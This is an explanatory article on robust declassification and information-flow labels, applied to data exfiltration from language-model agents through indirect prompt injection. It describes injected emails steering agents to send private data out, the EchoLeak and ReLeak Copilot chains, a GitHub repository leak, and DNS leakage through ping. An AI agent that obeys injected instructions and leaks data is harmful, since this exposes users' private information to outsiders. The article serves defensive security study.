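# Robust declassification and data exfiltration by prompt injection in language-model agents

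## How an agent leaks data, and the labels that describe it

A computer system that sometimes releases part of its private data on purpose has the security property called robust declassification if an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. A hospital that publishes monthly infection rates, for instance, intends to release some information about its patients, but not to let an outsider choose which patients the rates cover. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary programs, and it now matters for assistants built on language models, which read their users' mail and files alongside text from strangers and can also send messages. A stranger can write text that makes such an assistant *exfiltrate* private data, which means sending it to someone not entitled to read it.

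### The agent loop

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and read their results. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that searches a mailbox or sends a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes the simplest form of the loop. The agent's software passes the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model produces either a reply to the user or a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool with specific arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the surrounding software reads the request, runs the tool or refuses to, and adds the result to the end of the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and produces the next request or the final reply. The part of the agent that decides which tool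 to call next is the *planner*. In a basic agent, the planner passes on whatever call the model requested.

Their example of how this goes wrong needs only a mailbox. A user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. On an ordinary day the loop runs like this:

1. The model receives the request and calls the tool that reads emails.
2. The software fetches the emails and appends them to the conversation.
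3. The model writes a summary and calls the tool that sends email, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments.
4. The software sends the message and appends a confirmation, and the model reports to the user that the job is done.

Suppose an outsider wrote one of the fetched emails and included an instruction to ignore earlier ones and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. After step 2, that instruction is in the conversation with everything else. If the model follows it, the tool call at step 3 sends a private email to the outsider. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

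Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whispers in the Machine* that a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request as plain text in one channel, separated only by special marker tokens. Training teaches the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing enforces that priority. Tool results arrive in the same channel, so the model can mistake the text of an email for an instruction.

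Older computer systems had this problem too, and solved it by separating instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, gives the examples of processors that do not execute memory marked as data and databases that fix the structure of a query before inserting user input. A language model has no comparable boundary between the two. Developers have tried marking off untrusted text with delimiters and training detectors to spot instructions inside it, but persistent attackers have got past both. Forbidding a model to follow any instruction in a tool result would not work either, because users sometimes want an agent to act on text that a tool returned. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list.

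Evertz and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, access to Google Mail and Google Drive. They stored a four-digit password in a Drive document and instructed the models to keep passwords secret. The user then asked for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker had written. In 198 of 200 runs, the model fetched the document and emailed the password to the attacker, and in the other two it misused a tool. Telling a model to keep a secret therefore does not protect the secret by itself. The models date from 2024 and are small by present standards, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the same email would work on a current assistant.

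### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The attack needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them stops it. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in his weblog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An email account supplies all three, since it stores private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages.

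Ways for data to get out are the hardest of the three to count. Even a tool that isn't meant for sending data can disclose it. Costa and colleagues note that a search of the public web may leave a trace in some website's visitor statistics. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in the coding agent Claude Code, which required human approval for many shell commands that could contact unknown domains, but not for the network command ping. Ping has to look up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup was enough to carry secret keys to an attacker's server.

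A well-documented vulnerability in a deployed product affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's own data. Willison was commenting on the finders' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). For each question, Copilot searched the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and put whatever looked relevant into the model's context. An outsider could therefore get text into that context by sending an email, which the user never had to open. When a later question caused Copilot to retrieve the email, the model followed the instructions in it, picked sensitive information out of its context and wrote it into the web address of an image. The user's browser automatically fetched the image through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's page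 was allowed to contact, and that service passed the address, with the data inside it, to the attacker's server.

An attacker could have taken anything in the model's context by this route, including the chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter on outside links and its list of places from which the page could load images. Microsoft fixed the flaw and confirmed that it had affected no customers. Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source direct the model to privileged data in its context without the user's consent.

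The same laboratory, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, got data out of Copilot again in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three further chains on 3 December, all of them starting from an email. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data left:

- in the address of an image once more, this time with Microsoft's Bing service doing the fetching;
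- in a link inside a document that Copilot saved, when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file;
- directly to an outside server, from code that Copilot ran in a sandbox supposedly cut off from the network.

Cato reported the flaws in July and August, and Microsoft had patched all of them by 15 November. Cato knows of no exploitation. Closing channels one at a time seems unlikely to stop leaks, because the image channel came back through a different Microsoft service and the other two channels used Copilot's abilities to write files and run code.

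*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* checks eleven real attacks on agents, including one on Copilot, against five established security principles. The only principle that all eleven broke is secure information flow, which requires that sensitive data never reach a place that isn't cleared to receive it.

### Labels and how they combine

*Information-flow control* is the branch of security that enforces this principle by attaching labels to data, carrying them through every computation, and checking them before data leaves. A *confidentiality label* records who may read the data, or simply whether it is secret or public. An *integrity label* records who may have influenced the data, or simply whether it is trusted or untrusted. Integrity here refers to the data's origin rather than its accuracy, so a trusted email can still be wrong.

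Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". Public ⊑ secret, because copying public data into a secret file harms nobody, while the reverse copy is a leak. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because a program that expects doubtful input can safely take good input, whereas a stranger's text in a trusted place passes for the owner's. Pairing the two kinds of label gives four combinations, which form a diamond:

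```
               (untrusted, secret)
                /               \
   (untrusted, public)     (trusted, secret)
                \               /
                (trusted, public)
```

Data may move only up the lines. The two labels in the middle have no order between them, so data may not move from one to the other. Moving it from left to right would treat a stranger's text as trusted, and moving it from right to left would publish a secret. This structure is a lattice, so any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Anything computed from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

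A case in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building labels into its own products, shows the join at work. Researchers demonstrated an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories. A stranger posts a request in a public repository for information from a private one, and an agent with access to both publishes the answer. The stranger's post has the label (untrusted, public) and the private code has the label (trusted, secret). Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

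(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).

Combining the two sources produces the top label in the diamond, which neither source had on its own. That label covers private data together with untrusted text, which are two of the three elements of Willison's trifecta. The only missing element is a way to send the data out.

Plain "secret" is too coarse for an office, where different people may read different things. Costa and colleagues therefore also use the set of permitted readers as a confidentiality label. A larger set is lower in the order, since data that many may read can safely go to a few of them, and the join is the intersection: only someone who could read both sources may read what comes out of them. (For integrity the label can be the set of possible writers, and there the join is the union.) In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered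 emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who has no right to the figures yet, has written as well. After reading both emails, the agent's output has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so a reply to Marco cannot go out on the agent's own authority. Had Priya copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could answer him. This story has no attacker in it. The labels catch an honest blunder by the model just as well.

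### Labelling the email example

The table below labels each item in the summary example, assuming that the top email in the mailbox is a confidential message from the finance director and that the mail system can tell colleagues from outsiders.

| Item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions and tool descriptions | (trusted, public) | The developer wrote them, and they contain no secrets |
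| User's request | (trusted, public) | The user wrote it |
| Colleagues' emails about the project | (trusted, secret) | Insiders wrote them for insiders |
| Outsider's email | (untrusted, public) | An outsider wrote it and already knows its contents |
| Top email in the mailbox | (trusted, secret) | The finance director wrote it for the user |
| Everything the model has read after step 2 | (untrusted, secret) | Join of the labels of all the items read |
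| Summary | (untrusted, secret) | The model's output inherits the label of what it read |
| Call that sends the summary to the manager | (untrusted, secret) | Same |
| Call that sends the top email to the outsider | (untrusted, secret) | Same |

The *context label* is the combined label of everything the model has read so far, and the model's next output inherits it. Nobody can reliably trace which words in a long context influenced a given sentence of output, so Costa and colleagues conservatively assume in their basic scheme that all of them did. The summary therefore counts as untrusted even if the outsider's email had no effect on it.

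Some of these labels are the designer's choice. Costa and colleagues label a user's request trusted and public by default, but a request that quotes a contract should be labeled secret. A cautious designer might also label the whole mailbox (untrusted, secret), because coworkers forward text from outside, though the context label would be the same.

In the bottom two rows, the call that the user wanted and the call that steals the finance director's message have identical labels, even though they differ in what is sent, who receives it, and whose idea the call was.

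### Why some secrets have to get out

The strictest rule one could build on these labels is *noninterference*: secrets have no effect on what an observer sees, and untrusted input has no effect on trusted data. The confidentiality half has an exact statement. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data that the agent's tools can reach, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they agree on every item that a given observer may read. With any randomness in the model held fixed, a system P satisfies noninterference for that observer if

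d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

for every such pair. The observer, in other words, cannot tell from the results which state the system started in. The integrity half has the same form, with states that agree on all trusted items and results that must agree on them too.

Noninterference is a much stricter standard than the one Evertz and colleagues use for their measurements, which counts a leak when a fixed secret string appears in a message the attacker can observe. Their test is easy to run, and they offer it as a lower bound, but it would not detect a password spelled backwards. Noninterference rules that out, along with any paraphrase or hint.

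Noninterference also rules out the summary. Suppose that colleagues sent the project emails to the user but not to the manager, and compare two mailboxes that differ in only one of those emails. In the first mailbox, a colleague writes that the project is on schedule, and in the second, that it is a month late. The manager may not read either version, so the two mailboxes are equivalent to the manager, and noninterference requires the agent to send the manager the same message in both cases. A summary that meets this requirement cannot contain any news of the project. Giving the manager access to all the emails would solve this problem, but the integrity half of noninterference would still apply. If messages in the user's name have to be trusted, their text cannot depend on anything an outsider wrote, so the agent could not send a summary of recent emails if a supplier had written one of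 them. Costa and colleagues judge noninterference too restrictive for agents for this kind of reason. They say that enforcing it would essentially mean that once an agent had called any tool that may read secrets, it could no longer call one whose effects outsiders might see.

So a usable system needs exceptions, and the theory has one for each kind of label. *Declassification* deliberately lowers the confidentiality label of data so that the system can release it. *Endorsement* deliberately raises the integrity label of data so that the system treats it as trusted. Both are moves down a line in the diamond, which ordinary flow forbids. Raising integrity is a downward move because "untrusted" is at the top. A user who asks for the summary to go to the manager is asking for a declassification, which adds the manager to the summary's permitted readers. If the user read the draft and vouched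 for it, that would be an endorsement. Costa and colleagues also allow for a policy that accepts a bare yes or no extracted from an untrusted email, because an attacker can do little with a single bit.

The outsider also wants to declassify something, the finance director's message, by having it sent to an outside address. The two declassifications differ in who influenced the *release decision*, which covers whether to send, what to send and to whom. Microsoft builds this distinction into a sample policy for posting to a Teams channel. An agent may declassify on its own only if the call arose in a trusted context, where no injection can have triggered it. In any other context, the software asks the user first. Under that policy, the software in the email example would ask the user before sending either the summary or the stolen message, because the outsider's email was already in the context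 when the model made the call.

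## What robust declassification requires

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the requirement that an active attacker, who changes any data or code within reach, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only watches. The paper models a system as a set of states with steps between them. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) summarises the requirement as a condition that, for every attacker, removing all of the attacker's interference must not reduce what the attacker learns.

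Robustness makes a system much easier to review. A reviewer has to decide whether the system releases the right data, and if attackers can interfere, the answer may differ from one attack to the next. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic pointed out in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006) that a robust system releases the same information under every attack. The reviewer therefore only needs to judge what it releases when nobody interferes. For the hospital that publishes infection rates, that means reading an ordinary month's figures and deciding whether they are fit to publish.

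Ordinary access control doesn't achieve this. It can stop an attacker from calling the release operation, but the attacker may instead change something that trusted code reads before making the call.

### Whether to release, and what

Myers and colleagues start from a program of two lines:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

Here z is secret and y is public. The `declassify` operation copies a value unchanged and lowers its confidentiality label, and `skip` does nothing. The program violates noninterference because y can end up holding z, but the programmer evidently meant it to release z sometimes.

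If an attacker can set x, the attacker decides whether the release happens, so the declassification is not robust. Jia's *Information Flow Type Systems* gives the example of a program that prints a secret only when a variable called `debug` is true. Anyone may call the function that sets `debug`.

Now suppose the attacker cannot influence x but can influence z, perhaps by getting some other secret copied into it. The program then releases data when the programmer intended, but it releases the wrong secret. The attacker need not be able to read either secret. If the attacker can influence neither x nor z, the declassification is robust, because no other variable affects what flows into y. Whether these two lines are safe depends on who can write to their variables, so the requirement needs integrity labels as well as confidentiality labels.

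Influence can also be less visible than a branch or a swapped variable. Kanniwadi and Myers give the one-line program

p := u * s

where p is public, s is secret, and u is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. A passive attacker sees p = 0 whatever the secret is, and learns nothing. An active attacker sets u to 1 and reads s straight out of p.

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe a more realistic case. A service holds old data, which anyone may have, and new data under embargo:

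```
if request_time >= embargo_time
then return declassify(new_data)
else return old_data
```

The rule is what the service's owner wanted. But if the requester supplies `request_time`, they can get the new data early by giving a false, later time. The confidentiality of the data therefore depends on the integrity of the timestamp.

### The 2006 definition

Myers and colleagues gave an exact definition of robust declassification for a small programming language with assignments, conditionals and loops. They describe an attacker by two levels, one for what it can read and one for what it can write. Relative to that attacker, all data is either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted.

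The trusted part of the program is written c[•], a text with holes that the attacker fills with code. A hole can stand for the part of a distributed program that runs on someone else's machine, or for a point when outsiders may change untrusted variables. A passive attacker leaves the original untrusted code in the holes, and an active attacker replaces it with other code.

The inserted code must be a *fair attack*. It may use assignments, conditionals and loops, but it may read and write only variables that are both public and untrusted, and it may not contain `declassify`. These restrictions limit the question to flaws in the trusted code, since an attacker who could read secrets directly or declassify them at will would not need to exploit such flaws.

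The definition compares two memories, M₁ and M₂, each of which gives a value to every variable, and two attacks, a and a′. Write ⟨M, c[a]⟩ for the run that starts from memory M with attack a in the holes. The program c[•] is robust if, for all M₁ and M₂ and all fair attacks a and a′,

⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩ implies ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩.

Both ≅ and ≈ mean that the attacker cannot tell the two runs apart by watching the public variables change, and the difference between them matters only for programs that do not finish. A program satisfies the definition if, whenever attack a does not let the attacker tell M₁ from M₂, switching to attack a′ does not help. As expected, the program `if x then y := declassify(z)` with an untrusted x does not satisfy the definition. When two memories have different values of z, an attack that sets x to false hides the difference, but an attack that sets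 x to true reveals it.

Neither a nor a′ has to be the passive attack. One might expect the definition to fix a as "do nothing" and compare everything else with that, but Myers and colleagues have a program that would slip through:

```
x := 1;
[•];
while x > 0 do skip;
if x = 0 then y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

The variable x is untrusted. If the attacker does nothing, the program loops forever, so there is no finished run to use as a baseline. Comparing two attacks exposes the flaw. Setting x to −1 gets the attacker past the loop without a release, while setting it to 0 gets the attacker past the loop and reveals z.

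Runs that never finish are also the reason the premise uses ≅ and the conclusion uses ≈. Under the weak relation ≈, two runs count as alike unless both finish and they look different, so a run that never finishes counts as like any other. The strong relation ≅ also requires both runs to finish. Myers and colleagues use the weak relation in the conclusion because they ignore anything an attacker could infer from a program's hanging.

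The weak relation would not do for the premise. Consider a program that simply runs

[•]; x := declassify(y)

where the attacker can write to neither x nor y. This ought to be robust, since the program releases y whatever the attacker does. Now let the attacker put an endless loop in the hole. The declassification never runs, and any two memories with different values of y count as weakly alike. With a weak premise, the definition would go on to require that no other attack reveal the difference either, and the program would fail as soon as an attacker let it run. Any program that releases a secret after a hole would fail in the same way, which would bring back noninterference. The strong premise sets the looping attack aside. Myers and colleagues call its author a "sufficiently incompetent attacker", who manages to see less than someone who merely watches.

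### Laundering a secret through a password checker

Password checking shows how an attacker can abuse a release that any reviewer would approve. A Unix-style system stores a one-way hash of the password combined with a public string called the salt. At login, the system hashes the user's guess with the same salt and compares the result with the stored hash. Even a failed login reveals that the password is not the one the user tried, so the checker has to contain a declassification.

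An attacker could use the password checker to learn a different secret by putting that secret in place of the password. In *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), a set of notes on Myers's lectures, the adversary overwrites the password with the secret and then tests guesses against it. This is *laundering*, in which an attacker passes a secret through a release operation that exists for another purpose.

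Myers and colleagues write the attack as a short program. It has a secret, trusted variable x, which isn't a password, and a public variable y under the attacker's control. After a hole in which the attacker may set y, the program hashes x with the salt 0, as though x were a password, and runs the checker with y as the guess. It then sets a public variable z to 1 if they match and to 0 if they don't. They take two memories, in which x is 2 and 3, and two attacks, which set y to 0 and 2. The attacker then sees these values of z:

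| Secret x | Attack a: guess 0 | Attack a′: guess 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M₁: 2 | 0 | 1 |
| M₂: 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a guess of 0, both runs finish and look the same, so the premise of the definition holds. With a guess of 2, they look different, so the conclusion fails and the program is not robust. A guess of 0 also tells the attacker something, namely that x isn't 0, but the program fails robustness because the attacker chooses which fact about x to learn. If the program runs repeatedly, an attacker can try one value after another until one matches x.

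This program satisfies some rival definitions. Intransitive noninterference, for example, allows secrets out if they pass through a designated trusted component, as they do here. A typical version of that policy does not depend on who supplied the inputs.

### A rule for the compiler

Nobody can test a program against every pair of memories and every pair of attacks. Myers and colleagues therefore give typing rules that a compiler can check from the program's text, and they prove that every program that satisfies the rules is robust.

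The rules also need a *program-counter label*, written pc, which the compiler keeps for each point in the program. It combines the labels of everything that influenced whether execution reached that point. Inside the branches of `if x`, for example, pc includes the label of x. The pc label plays roughly the same role for a program's control flow as the context label does for an agent's conversation.

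Let ℓ′ be the label of an expression e before declassification and ℓ its label afterwards. The compiler accepts v := declassify(e, ℓ) only if

- pc is trusted;
- ℓ′ is trusted;
- ℓ and ℓ′ have the same integrity, so that declassifying data does not also endorse it;
- ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ the label of v, as for any assignment.

The requirement on pc stops the attacker from deciding whether data is released, and the requirement on ℓ′ stops them from choosing which data. The laundering program fails the requirement on ℓ′ because the checker has to declassify a hash of the attacker's guess. A further rule forbids holes inside a branch that runs depending on a secret, since code placed there could reveal the secret just by running.

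A legitimate login page also fails robust declassification, because the password guess comes from an untrusted user. To allow the page, the programmer has to endorse the guess, which means treating it as trusted, and this weakens the guarantee to what Myers and colleagues call qualified robustness.

An earlier rule was more permissive. Zdancewic (2003), in *A Type System for Robust Declassification*, required a trusted program point but did not require the declassified data to be trusted. Myers and colleagues show the gap with this program:

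```
[•];
if x then y := z
else y := v;
w := declassify(y)
```

The variables x, y, z and v are all secret and untrusted, and w is public. The declassification comes after the conditional and runs whichever branch is taken, so its program point is trusted and the 2003 rule accepts it. But x determines whether y holds z or v. Suppose two memories agree on z and differ on v. If an attacker makes x true, the program publishes z and the attacker cannot tell the memories apart. If the attacker makes x false, the program publishes v, which reveals the difference. The attacker can therefore affect what is revealed, so the program is not robust. The 2006 rule rejects it because y is untrusted.

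A fair attack could not set x in this program, because x is secret and fair attacks use only public variables. Myers and colleagues prove their theorem for a broader class of attacks, which may also write to untrusted variables that the attacker cannot read. This broader class is realistic, because an attacker may well be able to cause a change in a private file without being able to open it.

### When everyone is a possible attacker

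The 2006 definition assumes a single attacker with fixed power to read and write. In many systems, however, the parties distrust each other, and who counts as the attacker depends on each party's point of view. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, uses a series of ten auctions as an example. Alice and Bob each submit a secret bid to an auctioneer, whose program opens the bids once both are in and computes the winner.

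Alice worries that Bob might get her bid opened before he submits his own, and then win with the lowest bid that beats hers. She also worries that he might alter the variable that holds her bid, so that the program publishes her credit card number or her bid for the next auction. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may have doubts about the auctioneer. Chong and Myers therefore call a program *robust against all attackers* if, for every pair of parties p and q, it is robust against q with the powers that p believes q has.

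They derive a condition for checking this, which fits the reader and writer sets used as labels in the previous section. For a given declassification, let R₁ be the set of people who may read the data beforehand and R₂ the set who may read it afterwards. Let W be everyone who may have influenced either the data or the decision to release it. The condition amounts to

R₂ ∩ W ⊆ R₁,

and it has to hold from each party's point of view. Anyone who can read the data afterwards and had a hand in the release must have been able to read it already.

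In Alice's view, only she and the auctioneer can read or influence her bid before it is opened. Opening it lets Bob read it too, but Bob had no influence, so the declassification passes. The auctioneer did have influence, since he controls when the auction begins, but he gains nothing from the release because he could already read the bid. Alice must still trust him to run the auction properly.

This condition is more lenient than the 2006 typing rule, which requires trusted data for every declassification, including those that reveal nothing new to the attacker. Chong and Myers built their version into the compiler for Jif, which extends the Java programming language with labels. The compiler may not have complete information in advance about who will be entitled to act for whom, so it cannot prove that a given person is absent from W. It instead treats the possible writers as if they were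 a set of readers and checks an ordering between labels, which it can do with partial information.

### Programs that never finish

The 2006 definition is not useful for servers, which are meant to run indefinitely. It treats a run that never finishes as equivalent to any other run, so a program that never finishes counts as robust even if it releases secrets on request. Askarov and Myers raise this objection and replace the comparison of whole runs with an account of what the attacker knows at each moment.

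They define *attacker knowledge* as the set of starting memories that fit everything the attacker has observed so far. The set shrinks as the attacker learns. Take the program

[•]; low := u < h

where h is secret and equal to 7, u is the attacker's variable, and low is public. An attacker who sets u to 5 sees low become 1 and is left with the memories in which h is greater than 5. An attacker who sets u to 10 sees 0 and is left with those in which h is at most 10. An observable event that shrinks the set is a *release event*.

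Two sets of attacks then express robustness. *Attacker control*, written R, contains the attacks whose effect on the attacker's knowledge has been similar up to a given point in the run. *Release control*, written R▷, contains those of them that go on to produce some release event or let the program finish (or, if the attacker can notice a program hanging, that make it hang in an informative way). Let t be the run so far and r a continuation that contains a release event. The program is robust if, for every starting memory, attack and run of this kind,

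R▷(t) ⊆ R(t·r).

In words, all the attacks that could still lead to a release lead to the same release. Askarov and Myers try the condition on a series of small programs, each of which runs after a hole where the attacker can set u:

| Program | Robust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| low := u < h | No | With h = 7 and u = 5, only attacks that keep u below 7 give the same release |
| low := h; low′ := u < h | Yes | The first assignment already reveals h, so the second adds nothing |
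| if u > 0 then low := h else skip | No | The attacker decides whether the program releases h |
| while u > 0 do skip; low := h | Yes | The attacker can only prevent the release, by making the program hang |
| while u > h do skip; low := 1 | Depends | If the attacker can notice that the program hangs, hanging reveals that u > h |

By design, the definition excludes attacks that only block a release by making the program hang, as in the loop on u > 0. Askarov and Myers call these pure availability attacks, which may do damage but disclose nothing.

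The program that publishes h and then u < h also shows that the typing rule is stricter than the property it enforces. Publishing u < h requires declassifying an expression that contains the attacker's u. The 2006 rule forbids this even though the program has already published h, so a compiler that checks only labels will reject some harmless programs.

### Four runs and clumsy attackers

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, dispense with holes. In their language a program can take functions as inputs, so an attack can be an ordinary input value instead of inserted code. A program then has a secret input, with possible values v₁ and v₂, and an untrusted input, with possible values w₁ and w₂. Let tᵢⱼ be the record of the run with secret vᵢ and untrusted input wⱼ, and let ≈ mean that two records look the same to the attacker. The natural way to state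 robustness is

t₁₁ ≈ t₂₁ if and only if t₁₂ ≈ t₂₂.

If one untrusted input lets the attacker distinguish the secrets, then every other untrusted input does too. The password table has this form, and its four values of z are the four records.

If an attacker can distinguish two runs that differ only in their secrets, the program has released secret information and violates noninterference. Testing robustness takes four runs, because one has to repeat that comparison with a different untrusted input to detect whether the attacker influenced the release. The notes on Myers's lectures give the progression as one run for ordinary correctness, two for noninterference and four for robust declassification. The log of a single run therefore cannot by itself establish that a release was robust, however detailed it is.

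The "if and only if" version is too strict. For example, a program might take two words from the attacker and publish the first if a secret bit is 1 and the second otherwise. An attacker who supplies "red" and "blue" learns the bit, but one who supplies "red" twice learns nothing because the output is "red" either way. The program fails the test because the two attacks give different results, even though trusted code decided to release the bit and the attacker had no influence on that decision.

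Cecchetti and colleagues call this an *inept attack* and exclude the inputs that produce it, which they call irrelevant. Their definition becomes

w₁ is relevant and t₁₁ ≈ t₂₁ implies t₁₂ ≈ t₂₂.

The exclusion serves the same purpose as the strong premise of 2006, which excluded attackers who make the program loop, but it is much harder to state because deciding whether an input is irrelevant requires six conditions on the beginnings of four runs. The guarantee also covers only programs that never endorse anything. For programs that both declassify and endorse, Cecchetti and colleagues define a broader property, nonmalleable information flow. In *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), Cecchetti extends this work to what attackers learn from whether a program makes progress. He describes robust declassification as preventing an attacker from influencing the timing or content of declassifications.

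### Simulating the active attacker

Kanniwadi and Myers published a simpler definition in 2026, based on a method that cryptographers use to specify security. The method compares a real attacker with an ideal one who has fewer powers. A system is secure if some ideal attacker, called a *simulator* of the real one, can bring about everything that the real attacker can, so the real attacker's additional powers give it no advantage.

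For robust declassification, the ideal attackers are the passive ones. A program p satisfies it if

for every attacker A there is a passive attacker A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧.

⟦p | A⟧ stands for the behaviour of program p alongside attacker A, for every possible starting memory. It includes the program's trusted outputs and any values that the attacker announces. The announcements measure the attacker's knowledge, since an attacker can reliably announce a secret only after learning it. In the programming language that Kanniwadi and Myers use, an attacker may change untrusted variables before a command runs and read public variables after it. A passive attacker only reads public variables.

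Under this definition, p := u * s fails because an active attacker can set u to 1, read s from p and announce it. A passive attacker sees p = 0 whatever s is, so they cannot always announce the right value. The program that publishes h and then u < h passes, because a passive attacker who has read h can work out u < h for any u an active attacker might have chosen.

Noninterference has the same form as robust declassification but uses weaker ideal attackers, who are both passive and *incurious*, meaning that they read nothing from the program's memory. It therefore keeps the requirement that an attacker gain nothing by interfering, and adds that an attacker gain nothing by reading that memory.

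The new definition removes the need to exclude inept attackers. Kanniwadi and Myers adapt an example from the 2017 paper:

```
if s then p := u1
else p := 1 - u2
```

Here s is secret, p is public, and u1 and u2 are untrusted variables that start at zero. A passive attacker sees 0 if s is true and 1 if s is false, and so learns s. An attacker who sets u1 to 1 and leaves u2 at 0 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. In a four-run comparison without an exclusion, this is a violation, because one attack hides the secret and others reveal it. With simulation it is not a violation, because the passive attacker knows s, can calculate p for any u1 and u2, and so can imitate any active attacker, including one whose attack hides s.

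It also removes a dependence on how a program is written. Kanniwadi and Myers criticise the definitions that followed the 2001 one for relying on special events that a program emits whenever it declassifies or endorses, so two programs that behave identically can receive different verdicts. In their example, a function that always returns 0 fails the 2017 test for nonmalleable information flow if its text still contains certain endorsements, although no observer could distinguish it from a plain constant. The criticism seems more justified for the definitions that handle endorsement than for the basic 2006 one, where a declassification runs exactly like an ordinary copy and emits no special event.

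The simulation-based definition comes with typing rules that a compiler can enforce. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, if a program passes these rules, any attack on it is equivalent to one by an attacker who acts only at the program's declassifications and endorsements. If the program contains no endorsement that matters to the attacker, robust declassification follows. They checked all their theorems with the proof assistant Rocq. The result supports programmers' existing habit of auditing the release statements and little else. The theorem applies only to programs with no randomness of their own and assumes that trust between the parties stays fixed throughout a run. It does not cover what an attacker may learn from a program that never finishes.

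### Whether the release is proper

These definitions don't determine whether a system should release the information it does. Myers and colleagues state in their introduction that robustness is "not intended to be a complete answer" to whether a release is secure. The program x := declassify(y) is robust whatever y contains, if both variables are trusted. A payroll system that publishes every employee's salary each month is also robust if no outsider influences what it publishes or when.

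Other techniques deal with the content of a release. Delimited release requires the programmer to list the expressions whose values may become public, and quantitative approaches limit how much information gets out. Myers and colleagues regard robustness as a complement to these techniques because a specification of what may be released can have a flaw that an attacker will find. The laundering attack, for example, exploits the sensible specification "reveal whether the guess matches the password."

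*Language-Based Security for Low-Level MPC* (2024) states a theorem about protocols in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs to each other. If such a protocol is secure against participants who follow the rules and only observe, and it also has robust declassification, then it is secure against participants who cheat. Robust declassification alone does not make the protocol secure against either kind of participant.

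## Exfiltration by injected text as a violation of the requirement

The 2006 definition of robust declassification compares what an attacker observes as the secret data and the attack vary. Because this comparison does not depend on how a program works inside, it can also be made for an agent, even though nobody can determine a language model's decisions by reading its code. Myers and colleagues wrote the definition for ordinary programs, so the application to agents that follows is an interpretation, not a result they proved.

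### From program to agent

| In the definition | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Memory | Everything the tools can reach, such as a mailbox and files |
| Trusted program | The agent's software, the model, the developer's instructions and the user's request |
| Hole | An untrusted field in a tool's result, such as the body of an outsider's email |
| Attack | The text that the outsider puts in that field |
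| Program point | The model's context when it produces a tool call |
| Public variables | Whatever outsiders can observe, such as their own inboxes and web servers |
| Declassification | A tool call that outsiders can observe and that depends on secret data |
| Passive attacker | An outsider whose email is harmless |

In the original definition the attacker fills the holes with code, but in an agent they use text, which can have the same effect as code because a model may follow it. A fair attack cannot read secrets or contain its own `declassify`. The outsider is under similar limits, since they must write the email without knowing what is in the mailbox and cannot call the user's tools. An email that asks for "the top email" respects both limits, and any leak comes from what the trusted part of the system does with the request.

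Attackers differ in how much of the text they control. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) considers only attacks that insert instructions at a chosen place and leave the rest of the content intact, as a comment on someone else's web page would. The sender of an email, however, controls all of its text. An agent might be robust against an attacker who can only insert text but not against one who writes all of it.

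In a program, a reviewer can find the lines that release data by searching for `declassify`. An agent has only a general tool for sending messages, which may carry a lunch invitation or a password, so any call with effects that outsiders can see is a possible declassification. Since the model reads the whole context before choosing its next call, any untrusted field in that context may affect whether the call happens.

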